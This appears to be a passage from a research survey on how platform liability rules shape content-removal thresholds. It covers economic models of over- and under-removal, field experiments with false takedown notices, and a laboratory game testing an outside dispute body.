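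Under a safe harbor, L rises when the platform receives a valid notice about a post. Before then, L is close to zero. If it is one cent, the threshold is 99%, and the law gives the platform almost no reason to remove anything. After the notice, L might jump to $19, which would lower the threshold to 5%. The platform would therefore leave up a post with a 10% chance of being unlawful until it received a valid notice, and then remove it.

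A good complaint also contains evidence, which raises p. But the platform in this example would remove the post even if the complaint contained no new information, which is the incentive the appeals court described in *Zeran*.

The timing of removals in Europe is consistent with this. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that posts removed as illegal in 2024 had stayed online for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Yet most of the five platforms studied reported a median response time of less than 24 hours after a notice. Platforms may respond quickly to notices because the notices make them liable, but also because they had not known about the posts before.

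### Caps on the total fine

Suppose the law fines the platform in the example $19 for every unlawful post it leaves up, but caps the total at $40,000. With a 5% threshold, the platform pays $22,800 in fines and loses $27,600 through wrongful removals, for a total of $50,400. Because of the cap, it would pay only $40,000 if it stopped moderating and removed nothing.

With a cap of $60,000, the platform goes back to the 5% threshold. In this example the cap removes the whole incentive if it is below $50,400, the cost of the platform's best policy without a cap, and makes no difference if it is above that. Once the total fine is certain to reach its cap, L is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. In practice a regulator can usually set a fine below the maximum, or fine the company again later, so further violations still cost something.

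Tonneau and colleagues compared actual maximum fines with the cost of moderation. They simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. Cutting users' exposure to hateful German tweets by 80% would cost about $21 million a year, less than half of the €50 million maximum fine under NetzDG. For English tweets, the same reduction would cost about 1.3% of the company's global revenue, against a maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. They conclude that the fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them.

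If the chance of receiving the maximum German fine were below roughly 40%, the expected fine would be smaller than the cost of moderation. Five months after posting, hateful tweets in German were no more likely to have disappeared than those in languages with no comparable law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be because NetzDG's fines targeted reporting and procedural failures. Another possible reason is that the law's removal duties applied only after a complaint, while the study sampled tweets regardless of complaints. For a tweet that nobody reported, L may have been close to zero despite the €50 million maximum.

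### Tests of the whole system

Some laws require a platform's system to work well enough overall, rather than fining the platform for each mistake. *Improving Section 230, Preserving Democracy and Protecting Free Speech* (2023) proposes holding platforms to a statistical standard, and suggests that if Facebook is allowed an error rate of 1%, start-ups might be allowed 5%.

A platform facing such a test instead tries to remove as few lawful posts as possible while keeping its miss rate (the share of unlawful posts it leaves up) below a required limit. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. The next table applies it to the same 100,000 posts. The platform removes the highest-scoring groups first, and if it needs to remove only part of a group, it picks posts from that group at random.

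| Highest miss rate allowed | Posts removed | Lawful posts removed | Unlawful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24,800 | 13,920 | 2,720 |
| 10% | 38,400 | 26,160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 66,000 | 53,080 | 680 |
| 1% | 93,200 | 79,736 | 136 |

Halving the limit from 10% to 5% doubles the number of lawful posts removed. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) likewise notes that when a rule limits only one kind of error, the other can become large.

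The exact size of B no longer affects the threshold, as long as meeting the limit costs less than the fine for failing. A modest penalty for each wrongful removal would raise the threshold under the simple formula, but it might therefore have no effect here.

A cautious platform will also aim for a miss rate below the limit, because it can only estimate that rate from a sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and for each chose the threshold that just met a 5% error limit on that data. About half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate above 5%. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit, their method needs at least 59 known examples that the classifier has not trained on. A platform using this method with only 59 known unlawful posts would have to set its threshold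 low enough to catch all of them. With 1,000, it could miss about 38, rather than the 50 that a 5% limit seems to allow. A platform therefore needs the widest safety margins for rare offences, for which it has few examples.

How a rule defines error matters as much as the limit it sets. In the 1% row of the table, the proposed limit applies to missed unlawful posts, and the platform removes almost everything. If the 1% applied to all decisions, a platform like Twitter could comply by removing nothing, since more than 99% of tweets were not hateful. For this reason, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) regards overall accuracy as a poor measure. It uses precision to measure whether moderation interferes too much with free expression. A law could require both a low miss rate and high precision, but no threshold in the example achieves a miss rate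 of 10% and a precision of 70%.

Existing law is vaguer than any of these tests. Under Ofcom's draft guidance for the Online Safety Act, platforms would set their own targets for speed and accuracy. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024), a legal analysis of that draft, criticizes it for not making clear how much illegal content a platform may miss and still comply. A platform that doesn't know the limit has reason to assume a strict one, although the accuracy target discourages wrongful removals.

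### Four routes from the law to the classifier

The most direct way for a platform to respond to a feared penalty is to lower the threshold above which its software removes posts and leave the classifier unchanged. Elkan recommends this approach for cost-sensitive decisions in general because it keeps the probability estimate separate from the judgement about costs. It is also the easiest approach to audit, since anyone with access to the system can read the threshold.

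Legal caution can also enter through the training data. Elkan proved that changing the mix of training examples can, in theory, have the same effect as moving the threshold. To make a classifier with a 50% threshold behave as if its threshold were 5%, a platform would give each lawful example one nineteenth of its normal weight. (He also argued that for some common training methods the reweighting has little effect in practice.)

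Cautious labels can have a similar effect. Suppose a platform tells the people who label its training data to mark a post as unlawful whenever they have a real doubt about whether it is lawful, and they mark every post with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful. A classifier that learned those labels well would give all 40,000 posts in the top four groups scores near 100%, so the platform would remove them all even with a threshold of 50%. Checking calibration against the same labels would not reveal the problem.

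Experiments confirm that instructions to labellers can change what a classifier does. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and asked others whether the item broke a rule against those features. The first group's answers implied more violations, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 points for clothing and online comments. Models trained on the first group's answers found more violations than human judges did. But no participant faced legal pressure, so the experiments do not show that fear of liability has changed any platform's labels.

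Short deadlines push services toward removal by cutting the time for review. In the example, the groups at 10% and 30% contain 25,000 lawful posts and 5,000 unlawful ones. Careful reviewers could tell many of them apart. If the deadline passes first, the software uses only the score, and with a 5% threshold it removes all 30,000. Branum doubts that any service would risk the fine on a post it cannot verify within 48 hours. Truong and colleagues warn that tight deadlines, combined with fines for systematic failure, may lead platforms to remove too much. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's ruling.

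Fast removal has benefits, though. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, removing illegal posts within an average of nine hours cut their spread by about 95% or more. Removing them after an average of one day cut the number of people who saw them by only about 60%. Truong and colleagues suggest removing only obvious cases at once and showing doubtful posts to fewer people while somebody checks them.

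Finally, *The Bypass Strategy* argues that the Online Safety Act and Ofcom's draft guidance give platforms a reason to write house rules broader than the criminal law and enforce those instead. Most crimes depend partly on what a person intended, which software is bad at judging. In January 2010 a man joked on Twitter about blowing up Robin Hood Airport in England. A court convicted him, and he did not win his final appeal until 2012, but a moderator has only seconds to make the same judgement. A rule against any mention of blowing up an airport is far easier to apply, but it also forbids jokes like his.

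In its *Volume 5 illegal harms consultation*, Ofcom confirms that services may remove more than the law requires if their terms of service make this clear. Truong and colleagues report that platforms attribute more than 99% of the moderation decisions in the EU's public database to their terms of service rather than to illegality. These figures don't show that the law made those terms broad, because advertisers and users also want rules against lawful material, and platforms don't have to assess the legality of each post. *The Bypass Strategy* leaves open whether the incentive it describes will lead to over-removal.

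### Where the assumptions fail

The formula requires a true probability, which classifiers often don't supply. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type, tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank examples in the right order. He advises finding the best cut-off by testing. For moderation, that requires posts whose legality is already settled, and courts rule on very few. A platform mostly has its own reviewers' opinions, which may reflect the caution it is trying to measure.

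Costs also differ between posts. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001) describes problems in which costs and probabilities both vary between examples and have to be estimated. If a penalty grows with the number of people who see a post, the threshold should be lower for popular posts. Tonneau and colleagues found no sign of this for hate speech on Twitter, where popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Either L did not grow with a tweet's audience, or Twitter did not set its thresholds by L.

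The formula also assumes that the platform is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average costs. With the 5% threshold, the platform in the example leaves up 1,200 unlawful posts, each with a one in 2,800 chance of a $53,088 penalty, so it has a 35% chance of paying at least one penalty. A platform a thousand times larger would expect about 430 penalties and could budget for them. A single penalty could bankrupt a small forum, so the forum may act as if L were much higher than $19. If it acted as if L were $50, it would remove all 100,000 posts, or more plausibly stop accepting posts of that kind. A company could also act as if L were lower, because if the first penalty would bankrupt it, a second would not add to its losses.

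A large platform can budget reliably for penalties only if they are independent of each other, and often they aren't. A flaw in a classifier can let through thousands of similar posts, and one lawsuit or investigation can cover all of them, as when Sony and other music companies sued Cox over 10,017 works. The average penalty per post may be the same, but the worst case is far larger, which gives a cautious platform another reason to lower its removal threshold.

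Under a system-wide test, the treatment of one post can depend on what other people are posting. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates a moderation system that starts with a removal threshold of 0.7 and lowers it whenever the measured harmfulness of the whole platform rises above a target. A lawful post with a score of 0.65 could therefore stay up one week but be removed in another because other users posted more harmful material.

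## Economic models of when platforms remove too much or too little

A platform that wrongly removes a post usually loses much less than the person who wrote it and the people who would have read it, so it has a reason to remove too much. But it also bears only part of the harm from the unlawful posts it leaves up, which gives it a reason to remove too little. Economists have modelled both problems, and their results depend heavily on how much they assume the platform loses from a wrongful removal.

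### Collateral censorship

Suppose an employee writes on an investor forum that her company is hiding its losses. If she is right, the post could save shareholders a lot of money. The forum's operator earns perhaps a fraction of a cent from the advertisement beside it. If the company threatens to sue the operator for defamation, the operator has almost no reason to risk a lawsuit, so it deletes the post.

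Legal scholars use the term "collateral censorship" for a private intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, credits the idea to a 1999 article by J.M. Balkin. Liability also leads speakers to censor themselves, and they rarely capture the full value of what they say, but Wu argues that a platform captures even less of that value and faces more risk. For example, an employee who posts about her company's accounts on a message board may have seen them, and she may want to warn people, build a reputation or get revenge. The site's operator has none of these motives, hasn't seen the accounts, and has many other posts to check. Its advertising income depends on having plenty of posts but hardly at all on any particular one.

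The employee could pay the board to take the risk or promise to cover its legal costs, but bargaining over each post would be expensive, and her promise is worth little if she has no money. Some supporters of liability argue that platforms that delete too much will lose customers. Wu expects this to limit the problem but not eliminate it, because users often have little real choice of platform and are poorly informed about how each one behaves.

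Wu emphasizes a limit to this argument. Collateral censorship arises when the law applies a rule written for speakers to a platform with different interests. The argument is therefore stronger against treating the board as the author of a defamatory post than against requiring it to run a decent complaints system. But a badly designed requirement of that kind can still cause over-removal, as a very strict limit on the miss rate would.

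### Vague standards

Many of platforms' legal duties are vague, such as removing material "expeditiously" or taking "proportionate" measures. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that vagueness can make a company too cautious or not cautious enough. Their example is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields, but the reasoning also applies to a platform deciding how much doubtful material to leave up.

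To isolate the effect of vagueness, suppose the platform receives the full benefit of the material it leaves up, which rules out collateral censorship. Under the ideal policy, that material does $1 million of harm a year. There is a 40% chance that a court will find even this policy too lax and make the platform pay for all the harm. Loosening the policy slightly would add $20,000 of harm and, because the policy is ideal, about $20,000 of benefit.

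If loosening the policy also raises the chance of liability from 40% to 43%, the platform's expected payment rises by $38,600, from $400,000 to $438,600. That increase is nearly twice the benefit, so the platform will choose a policy stricter than the ideal one. If the chance rises only to 41%, the expected payment rises by $18,200, which is less than the benefit, so the platform will choose a policy that is too lax.

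In general, let D be the total harm under the ideal policy and F the chance of liability. Let ΔD and ΔF be the amounts by which a small loosening raises them. The platform over-complies if

ΔF × D > (1 − F) × ΔD

and under-complies if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the added risk of having to pay for everything ($30,000 in the 43% case). The right side is the part of the added harm that the platform expects to escape paying for ($12,000).

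The way courts calculate damages also affects over-compliance. Calfee and Craswell show that a platform would never over-comply if it had to pay only for harm beyond what the standard allowed, because a slight breach would then cost it very little. They also correct economists' common recommendation to divide damages by the chance of punishment, which is meant to stop offenders from profiting from the times they escape. In the 43% case, that would multiply damages by 2.5 and make the over-compliance worse. The best multiplier there is about 0.53, which cuts damages nearly in half.

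### Harm by people who cannot pay

The economic case for platform liability is strongest when the person who causes the harm can't pay for it. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that sells access to its users, for instance to advertisers. Some advertisers are harmful, and the platform can't tell which without auditing them. The platform announces a price and a level of auditing, advertisers decide whether to join, and the platform blocks the harmful ones it detects. Harmed users can then sue.

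Suppose a safe advertisement is worth $20 to the advertiser and has a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm. A fraudulent one is worth $40 to the fraudster and has a 50% chance of doing the same harm. The advertisers have no money to pay damages. The platform charges $20, the most that safe advertisers will pay.

With no liability, the platform earns $20 from each fraudulent advertisement and does no auditing. If it has to pay for all the harm, it loses $30 on each one, because its expected damages are $50. But society loses only $10, the $50 of expected harm minus the $40 the fraudster gains. The platform therefore spends too much on auditing. The formula in Hua and Spier sets the best liability at $60 for each $100 of harm, which makes the platform's loss equal to society's $10 loss.

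That result counts a fraudster's gains as a benefit to society. Anyone who gives them no weight should prefer full liability.

In Hua and Spier's main model, the platform never blocks a safe advertiser by mistake, so too much auditing also doesn't mean over-removal. When they add such mistakes, the platform audits less, because each mistake loses it a paying customer, and the best level of liability stays the same or goes up. Wu's argument leads to the opposite conclusion. The results differ because Hua and Spier assume that every safe advertiser pays the platform and that users gain nothing from seeing an advertisement, so a wrongful removal doesn't harm users. These assumptions are reasonable for the fake investment advertisements in the Frankfurt case against Meta, but not for the employee's post about hidden losses.

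Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019), in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, reach a similar conclusion about hosts in the EU without a formal model. They compare the incentives of platforms, users and victims. A platform has some reason to remove illegal material, because users may leave if it cheats or annoys them. But some of the harm falls on others, such as the owners of counterfeited brands, so the platform may monitor too little. They recommend making hosts liable for negligence, with a counter-notice procedure and protection for hosts that monitor voluntarily. The Digital Services Act has since added a provision for such protection. They also warn about censorship and the burden on small entrants. However, negligence is the sort of rule that Calfee and Craswell analyse, so its effect would depend on how clearly courts defined it.

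Weak liability can also affect which platforms succeed. Beard, Ford and Stern (2018), in *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets*, model competition between platforms with different amounts of pirated material. When liability is minimal, platforms with a lot of pirated material are the most profitable. A greater risk of liability can make room for platforms that offer legitimate material.

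### A filter that makes both kinds of mistake

Wrongful removals are central to the copyright filter model in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024). A platform earns advertising income from uploads and chooses how strict a filter to build. A stricter filter blocks more infringing uploads, but also more lawful ones. A copyright owner finds some of the infringing uploads that get through and sends notices, which cost the platform money to process.

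With no liability, the platform builds no filter, because blocking uploads only reduces its income. Under a safe harbor, it removes whatever the owner reports and never pays damages, so its only reason to filter is to have fewer notices to handle. It ignores the harm from infringements that nobody finds, which tends to make the filter too lax. It also ignores the value of uploads to the people who make and watch them, which tends to make the filter too strict.

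Either effect can be larger. Suppose 80% of uploads are lawful, and the owner finds half of the infringing ones that get past the filter and loses $100 on each of the rest. A notice costs the platform $40 to handle. Each upload that stays up is worth $1 to the platform and $20 to its uploader and viewers. If the filter blocks lawful uploads at one fifth of the rate at which it blocks infringing ones, it will be too lax under the safe harbor. The formula in De Chiara and colleagues then sets the charge to the platform at $48 for each infringement the owner finds, even if the platform removes it promptly. If the filter blocks lawful uploads at three fifths of that rate, the charge is minus $16. The platform would filter too strictly even without liability for damages, and the state would have to pay it $16 for each infringement the owner finds to make it filter less.

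In a simulation by De Chiara and colleagues, the best charge raised total welfare by 38% compared with current policy. Copyright owners gained, while the platform, users and uploaders lost. The size of the increase depends on the parameter values they chose, but the simulation shows that a rule can raise total welfare and still leave users with less to watch.

The safe harbor can also lead one platform to remove both too little and too much. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (Sag, 2017) gives the example of a karaoke version of a Taylor Swift song that a user posted on YouTube in 2014. It infringed copyright, but YouTube had no reason to check until somebody complained. In 2008, YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign commercials after dubious copyright claims. McCain's campaign had a good fair-use argument, but the commercials stayed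 down for ten days.

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a platform can spend more to make its filter stricter, but not to make it better at telling parody from piracy. The model therefore can't show whether liability would lead platforms to invest in accuracy.

### Removal without liability

Platforms also remove lawful material for commercial reasons. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models a platform that faces no liability. Its potential users range from mild to extreme. Extreme users get the most out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cut-off for how extreme posts can be and removes everything above it, and people then decide whether to stay.

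If the benefit of reading is 0.3 and the benefit of posting is 0.2 times a user's extremeness (on a scale from 0 to 1), 54% of people join an unmoderated platform, because the mildest 46% find it too unpleasant. If the platform removes everything posted by the most extreme 23%, those people leave but all the milder ones join, and membership rises to 77%. A platform whose advertisers pay per user would therefore moderate even without any law.

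Liu and colleagues find that when platforms moderate, those funded by advertising are less strict than would be best for society, and those funded by subscriptions are stricter. An advertising platform wants as many users as possible, while a subscription platform can charge more if its users see less that upsets them. An advertising platform may also gain nothing from better moderation technology and so have no reason to develop it. The model covers posts that readers dislike, which are often lawful, so it offers little evidence about how many unlawful posts a platform would miss.

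### Deleting or checking

A platform that fears liability could pay for more reviewers or a better classifier instead of lowering its removal threshold. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) includes this choice. As De Chiara and colleagues describe the model, the platform knows only the probability that each post is harmful, and accurate review costs more than inaccurate review.

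Liability encourages a platform to check a post when checking costs less than the expected cost of deciding without it. Suppose a post has a 30% chance of being unlawful, removing a lawful post costs the platform $1, and leaving an unlawful post up carries an expected penalty of $1. Deleting the post then costs 70 cents on average, while leaving it up costs 30 cents. Without a review, the platform would leave the post up, and it would pay a perfectly accurate reviewer at most 30 cents to check it.

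If the expected penalty rises to $19, leaving the post up costs the platform $5.70 on average, while deleting it costs 70 cents. The platform therefore deletes it, and would now pay up to 70 cents to check first whether the post is lawful. Raising the penalty further does not increase that amount, because the platform can still delete the post for 70 cents. If a check costs $1, the platform will not buy one, however high the penalty for leaving posts up. But if a wrongful removal cost the platform $10 and the penalty stayed at $19, the platform would pay up to $5.70 for a check.

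Liability for unlawful posts can therefore encourage accuracy, but only up to a limit set by how much the platform loses from wrongful removals. This explains much of the disagreement between Wu, who assumes that platforms lose almost nothing by deleting a post, and Hua and Spier, who assume that they lose a paying customer. Larger platforms can also justify spending more on accuracy. A platform with a million such posts could justify spending up to $700,000 on a classifier that judged them perfectly, while a forum with a hundred could justify only $70.

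### Predictions that separate the accounts

If platforms lower their removal thresholds in response to a higher penalty, recall should rise and precision should fall. If they check posts more carefully instead, recall can rise while precision holds steady or improves, and their spending on review should increase. Removals could increase in both cases, so researchers can't tell the two responses apart by counting deleted posts.

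Collateral censorship should also make a platform more likely to keep a paid advertisement or a video that earns it money than an unpaid post with a similar audience when the complaint is weak. If vague standards cause wrongful removals, a clearer rule should reduce them even when the penalty stays the same. If revenue matters more than law, removals should differ between advertising and subscription platforms in the same country, and should change little when liability changes.

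It is harder to tell whether a law has caused over-removal or corrected under-removal, because a lower threshold reduces precision in both cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, lowering the threshold to 5% removed five more lawful posts for each additional unlawful one. The change is an improvement only if leaving up an unlawful post does more than five times as much harm, on average, as removing a lawful one.

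## Experiments with false notices and in the laboratory

If liability makes providers remove lawful material, they will probably act on some complaints that are plainly wrong. Researchers have tested this by posting harmless material and then complaining about it themselves. Because they chose the material, they know the right decision, which is rarely the case in a real dispute. Other researchers have had people make the provider's choice in a laboratory game, varying the penalties to see whether decisions change.

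### Two texts out of copyright

In 2003 three Oxford researchers, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung, put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a large British provider and the other by a large American one. The book is Victorian, and its copyright had long expired. The researchers then complained to both companies in the name of the nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert recalls in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (2004) that the British company took the site down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions.

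The American company also wanted a declaration of good faith, which US copyright law requires. The researchers stopped there because they would have had to lie under penalty of perjury. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that they thought the company might have removed the page if they had gone on, since nothing suggested that its staff had looked at it. The US rule may therefore have worked by deterring the complainant, without making the company check anything. With only one company in each country, the difference could also come from the companies rather than the law.

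Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version of the experiment in 2004 with ten Dutch providers. The test page contained an 1871 fable by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, with its date and a public-domain notice. A few weeks later, an invented legal adviser to an invented society wrote to each provider from a Hotmail address. He claimed the copyright and warned that the provider would be liable under EU law if it didn't act immediately.

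Seven of the ten providers removed the text. Yourhosting took three hours to remove it, and told the complainant that it normally asked for written proof but had made an exception. iFast sent him its customer's address, date of birth and telephone number, which he hadn't asked for, and later removed the page. Two providers sent a questionnaire first. The complainant returned it with the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and no new evidence, and both then removed the page.

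Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read it. Its lawyer pointed out that the author had died in 1887. (Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still advised it, but reports giving it no special treatment.) UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler's page stayed up because the company never dealt with the complaint.

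The 70% removal rate probably overestimates what would happen to real customers, because the invented ones never answered their providers. Nas designed the test that way to see what providers would do on their own. LaDot, one of the seven providers that removed the page, had told the complainant that he would have to go to the police or a court if the customer claimed to have permission, so a one-line reply from the customer might have kept the page online.

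Keeping the page up carried almost no legal risk. A Dutch court had held in 1999 that a provider could be liable only if the complaint left no reasonable doubt about the infringement, and anyone who read this page to the end would have had strong reason to doubt it. According to Nas, the seven providers that removed the text did so without looking at it, so they don't seem to have weighed a doubtful case and chosen caution. Their behavior fits the earlier argument that a platform won't pay for a check that costs more than it would lose by deleting a lawful post.

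### Vague rules in India

In April 2011 India gave online services 36 hours to act on complaints about broad categories of material, including anything "disparaging" or that could "harm minors in any way". For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies, which he did not name. By his count, six removed more than they should have.

Some of the sites removed things Dara hadn't complained about. He asked one news site to delete a single reader's comment about the campaign for a new state of Telangana, and it deleted all 15 comments under the article. He asked another to delete a comment in favour of legal sports betting, and it deleted that one and the seven below it, including one that argued against legal betting. A third deleted a comment he had written himself, agreeing with another reader that protesting students should not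 use violence.

He also complained to three search engines about three websites connected with gambling, one of which published only papers on the mathematics of gambling. One engine's lawyers replied that the rules didn't apply to search engines, but the engine then removed every page of all three sites from its results, more than 2,000 pages per site.

Companies defended some material, though. A shopping site refused to withdraw a brand of nappies after Dara complained that they harmed minors by causing rashes, and its lawyers threatened him with legal action. The news site that deleted eight comments on betting kept its own article on gambling, which it defended as a contribution to public debate. Both responses fit the theory of collateral censorship, since a shop earns money from its listings and a newspaper cares more about its articles than about its readers' comments. But these are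 only two cases, and the rules did not cover a site's own journalism, so the news site may have risked less by keeping its article than by keeping the comments.

The count of six should also be treated with caution. One of the search engines may have been getting its results from another, which would make two of the six removals a single decision. Two of the gambling sites offered online gambling, which may have been illegal in India, and the rules covered anything "relating" to gambling. A company that removed those sites may simply have obeyed a bad rule. The untargeted comments are better evidence, because no complaint or rule required the news sites to delete them.

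Dara partly blames the short deadline. Yet one search engine took five days to reply and another took seven to remove the links, so a lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. He also suspects that the companies lacked the legal expertise to judge the complaints, or didn't want to use it on readers' comments.

### Lawful and infringing clips in Israel

Nas's test used only lawful material, so a provider that ignored every complaint would have got a perfect result. To find out whether providers can tell valid complaints from invalid ones, researchers have to plant both lawful and unlawful material.

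Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, ran such an experiment on Israeli video and image sites. In 2013 their team made pairs of clips. One clip might have the team's own footage with a copyrighted song over it, and the other would have the same footage without the song. The team uploaded the clips, checked whether the sites blocked any automatically, and then sent notices about those that remained. IPKat's *TILTing perspectives 2017* (2017), a report on a talk by Perel, adds that the uploads included a video that fair use would protect.

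According to *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, Copyright Evidence's summary of the results, 25% of video sites and 10% of image sites filtered uploads. After a notice, half of the video sites removed infringing material, but only 12.5% of the image sites did. Some sites also removed lawful material when the researchers asked them to, and Perel saw no consistent standard behind the decisions.

Most of the image sites therefore made the opposite mistake to the Dutch providers by leaving infringing material up after someone had reported it. The figures are weak evidence, since 12.5% could be one site out of eight, but they suggest that a legal complaint does not always lead to removal.

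Perel also warned that tests like these may break a site's terms of use, and perhaps laws against computer intrusion. The team had approval from a university ethics committee and told the sites about the study afterwards. Perel wants a legal safe harbor for such research. Without one, repeating these tests on today's largest platforms is legally risky.

### What the field tests can tell us about software

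These tests are too small to estimate the rate of wrongful removal. Nas chose the ten providers to cover different kinds of company, not at random. Even in a random sample, seven removals out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

The four studies are also old, and in most of them people handled the complaints, whereas software now often acts before anybody complains. Only the Israeli study looked for automatic filtering, in 2013. None of them measured where platforms set their removal thresholds today.

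The reason for the Dutch failures is more likely than the failure rate to carry over to automated moderation. Providers skipped a simple check because they lost nothing by skipping it. Software can make some checks very easy. For example, a language model could detect a public-domain notice at the bottom of a page. Whether a platform uses one for that depends on what the platform loses by being wrong.

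False complaints have also become harder to spot. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a real case in which somebody copied a critical article onto a fake website and then told Google that the original was the copy. Software that only compared the two texts would find a match, which would seem to confirm the complaint.

A further weakness is that none of the tests isolated the effect of liability. Nas threatened every provider with the same law, so the test doesn't show how many would have removed the page after a polite request without a threat. The Oxford researchers compared two legal systems, but tested only one company in each. Some providers gave in to baseless complaints, as the liability account predicts, but carelessness would produce the same result.

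Many studies of over-removal come from academics or advocates who want to protect users' speech, according to an annotated list of such studies by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The Center hopes for more data from people on the other side, such as rightsholders and victims of defamation, on how often companies fail to remove material the law requires them to remove.

### A game about mazes

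A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of penalties from that of carelessness, because the experimenter sets the penalties. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, ran such an experiment to test a remedy that Husovec had proposed earlier, under which users could appeal the removal of their posts to an outside body and the provider would have to pay if it lost.

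In a laboratory experiment, 148 students at Tilburg University played in pairs. One student acted as the provider and the other as the creator of a post, and they swapped roles every five rounds. The instructions called them A and B and never mentioned the internet.

In each round the provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing a post and "no" for keeping it. Half of the mazes had a solution, so half of the posts were in effect unlawful. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze but had no say in the answer.

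Both players started each round with 10 tokens. A removal cost the creator 4 tokens and the provider nothing, whether or not the post was lawful. Keeping a lawful post cost nothing, but each unlawful post the provider kept added 10 percentage points to its chance of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds. A set was worth about 50 tokens to the provider, so each of these mistakes cost it about 5 tokens on average.

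In the earlier formula, L was about 5 and B was zero, so the removal threshold was zero. A provider who cared only about money would remove a post if there were any doubt that it was lawful.

The creator could pay 2 tokens to object, but the computer forwarded only a quarter of objections to the provider. If an objection got through, the provider could lose a token and had a chance to change the decision. Even if the provider then always reversed the removal, objecting would leave the creator with 5 tokens on average, compared with 6 for accepting the removal.

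All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. About half then played another 15 under the same rules, while the rest played 15 with the outside body added. In the second 15 rounds, providers without the outside body made the wrong initial decision 42% of the time, and 72% of those mistakes were wrongful removals.

Providers strongly favored removal, but less than purely self-interested providers would have. They kept 35% of the posts, and about a third of those were unlawful. Perhaps they trusted their reading of the maze too much, or didn't like taking 4 tokens from their partner.

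The lean toward removal also grew during the game. In the first 15 rounds, only 28% of decisions were wrong, and 59% of the mistakes were removals. Fiala and Husovec conclude that providers learned to play safe. But the later mazes also seem to have been harder. In a separate survey of 48 students, most could solve seven of the mazes from the first half of the game and only three from the second. Harder mazes would lead to more mistakes and give a nervous provider more reason to remove content. Experience may well have mattered, but this comparison can't show how much.

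### Adding a dispute body

In the version with the outside body, a creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to complain to that body, which always ruled correctly. If the creator was right, the provider had to reverse the decision and pay the creator 8 tokens.

A creator who contested a removal to the end finished the round with 11 tokens if they won and minus 1 if they lost. A creator who accepted the removal finished with 6. If the provider never backed down, contesting was worthwhile for a creator who was more than about 58% sure that the removal was wrong.

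| Last 15 rounds | Without dispute body | With dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful, removed | 35% | 29% |
| Lawful, removed (false positives) | 30% | 19% |
| Unlawful, kept (false negatives) | 12% | 18% |
| Lawful, kept | 23% | 33% |
| All initial mistakes | 42% | 37% |
| Share of removals that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |

In the providers' own decisions, one kind of error mostly replaced the other. Wrongful removals fell by 11 percentage points, while wrongly kept posts rose by 6 points, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Total initial mistakes fell from 42% to 37%, but this change was not significant either. Precision rose from 54% to 60% and recall fell from 74% to 62%, as would be expected from a higher removal threshold.

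The payoffs explain this quite well. Creators objected to roughly two thirds of wrongful removals, and nearly always went to the dispute body if the objection failed. A wrongful removal therefore cost the provider about 4.5 tokens on average, close to the 5 tokens for wrongly keeping a post. With those costs the formula gives a threshold of a little under 50%, and the two kinds of error were about equally common.

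Providers became more accurate only on the easy mazes, where the share of correct initial decisions rose from 61% to 74%. On the difficult mazes, the share went from 56% to 55%. The threat of a fee can make people look harder, but that doesn't help if 15 seconds is too short to find the answer.

Objections helped a little more. When the dispute body was available, providers changed their decisions after 17 of the 30 objections that reached them, compared with one of seven without it. That brought correct decisions to 64%, still not significantly better than 58%. The dispute body itself added the remaining 11 points. Creators complained to it in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times.

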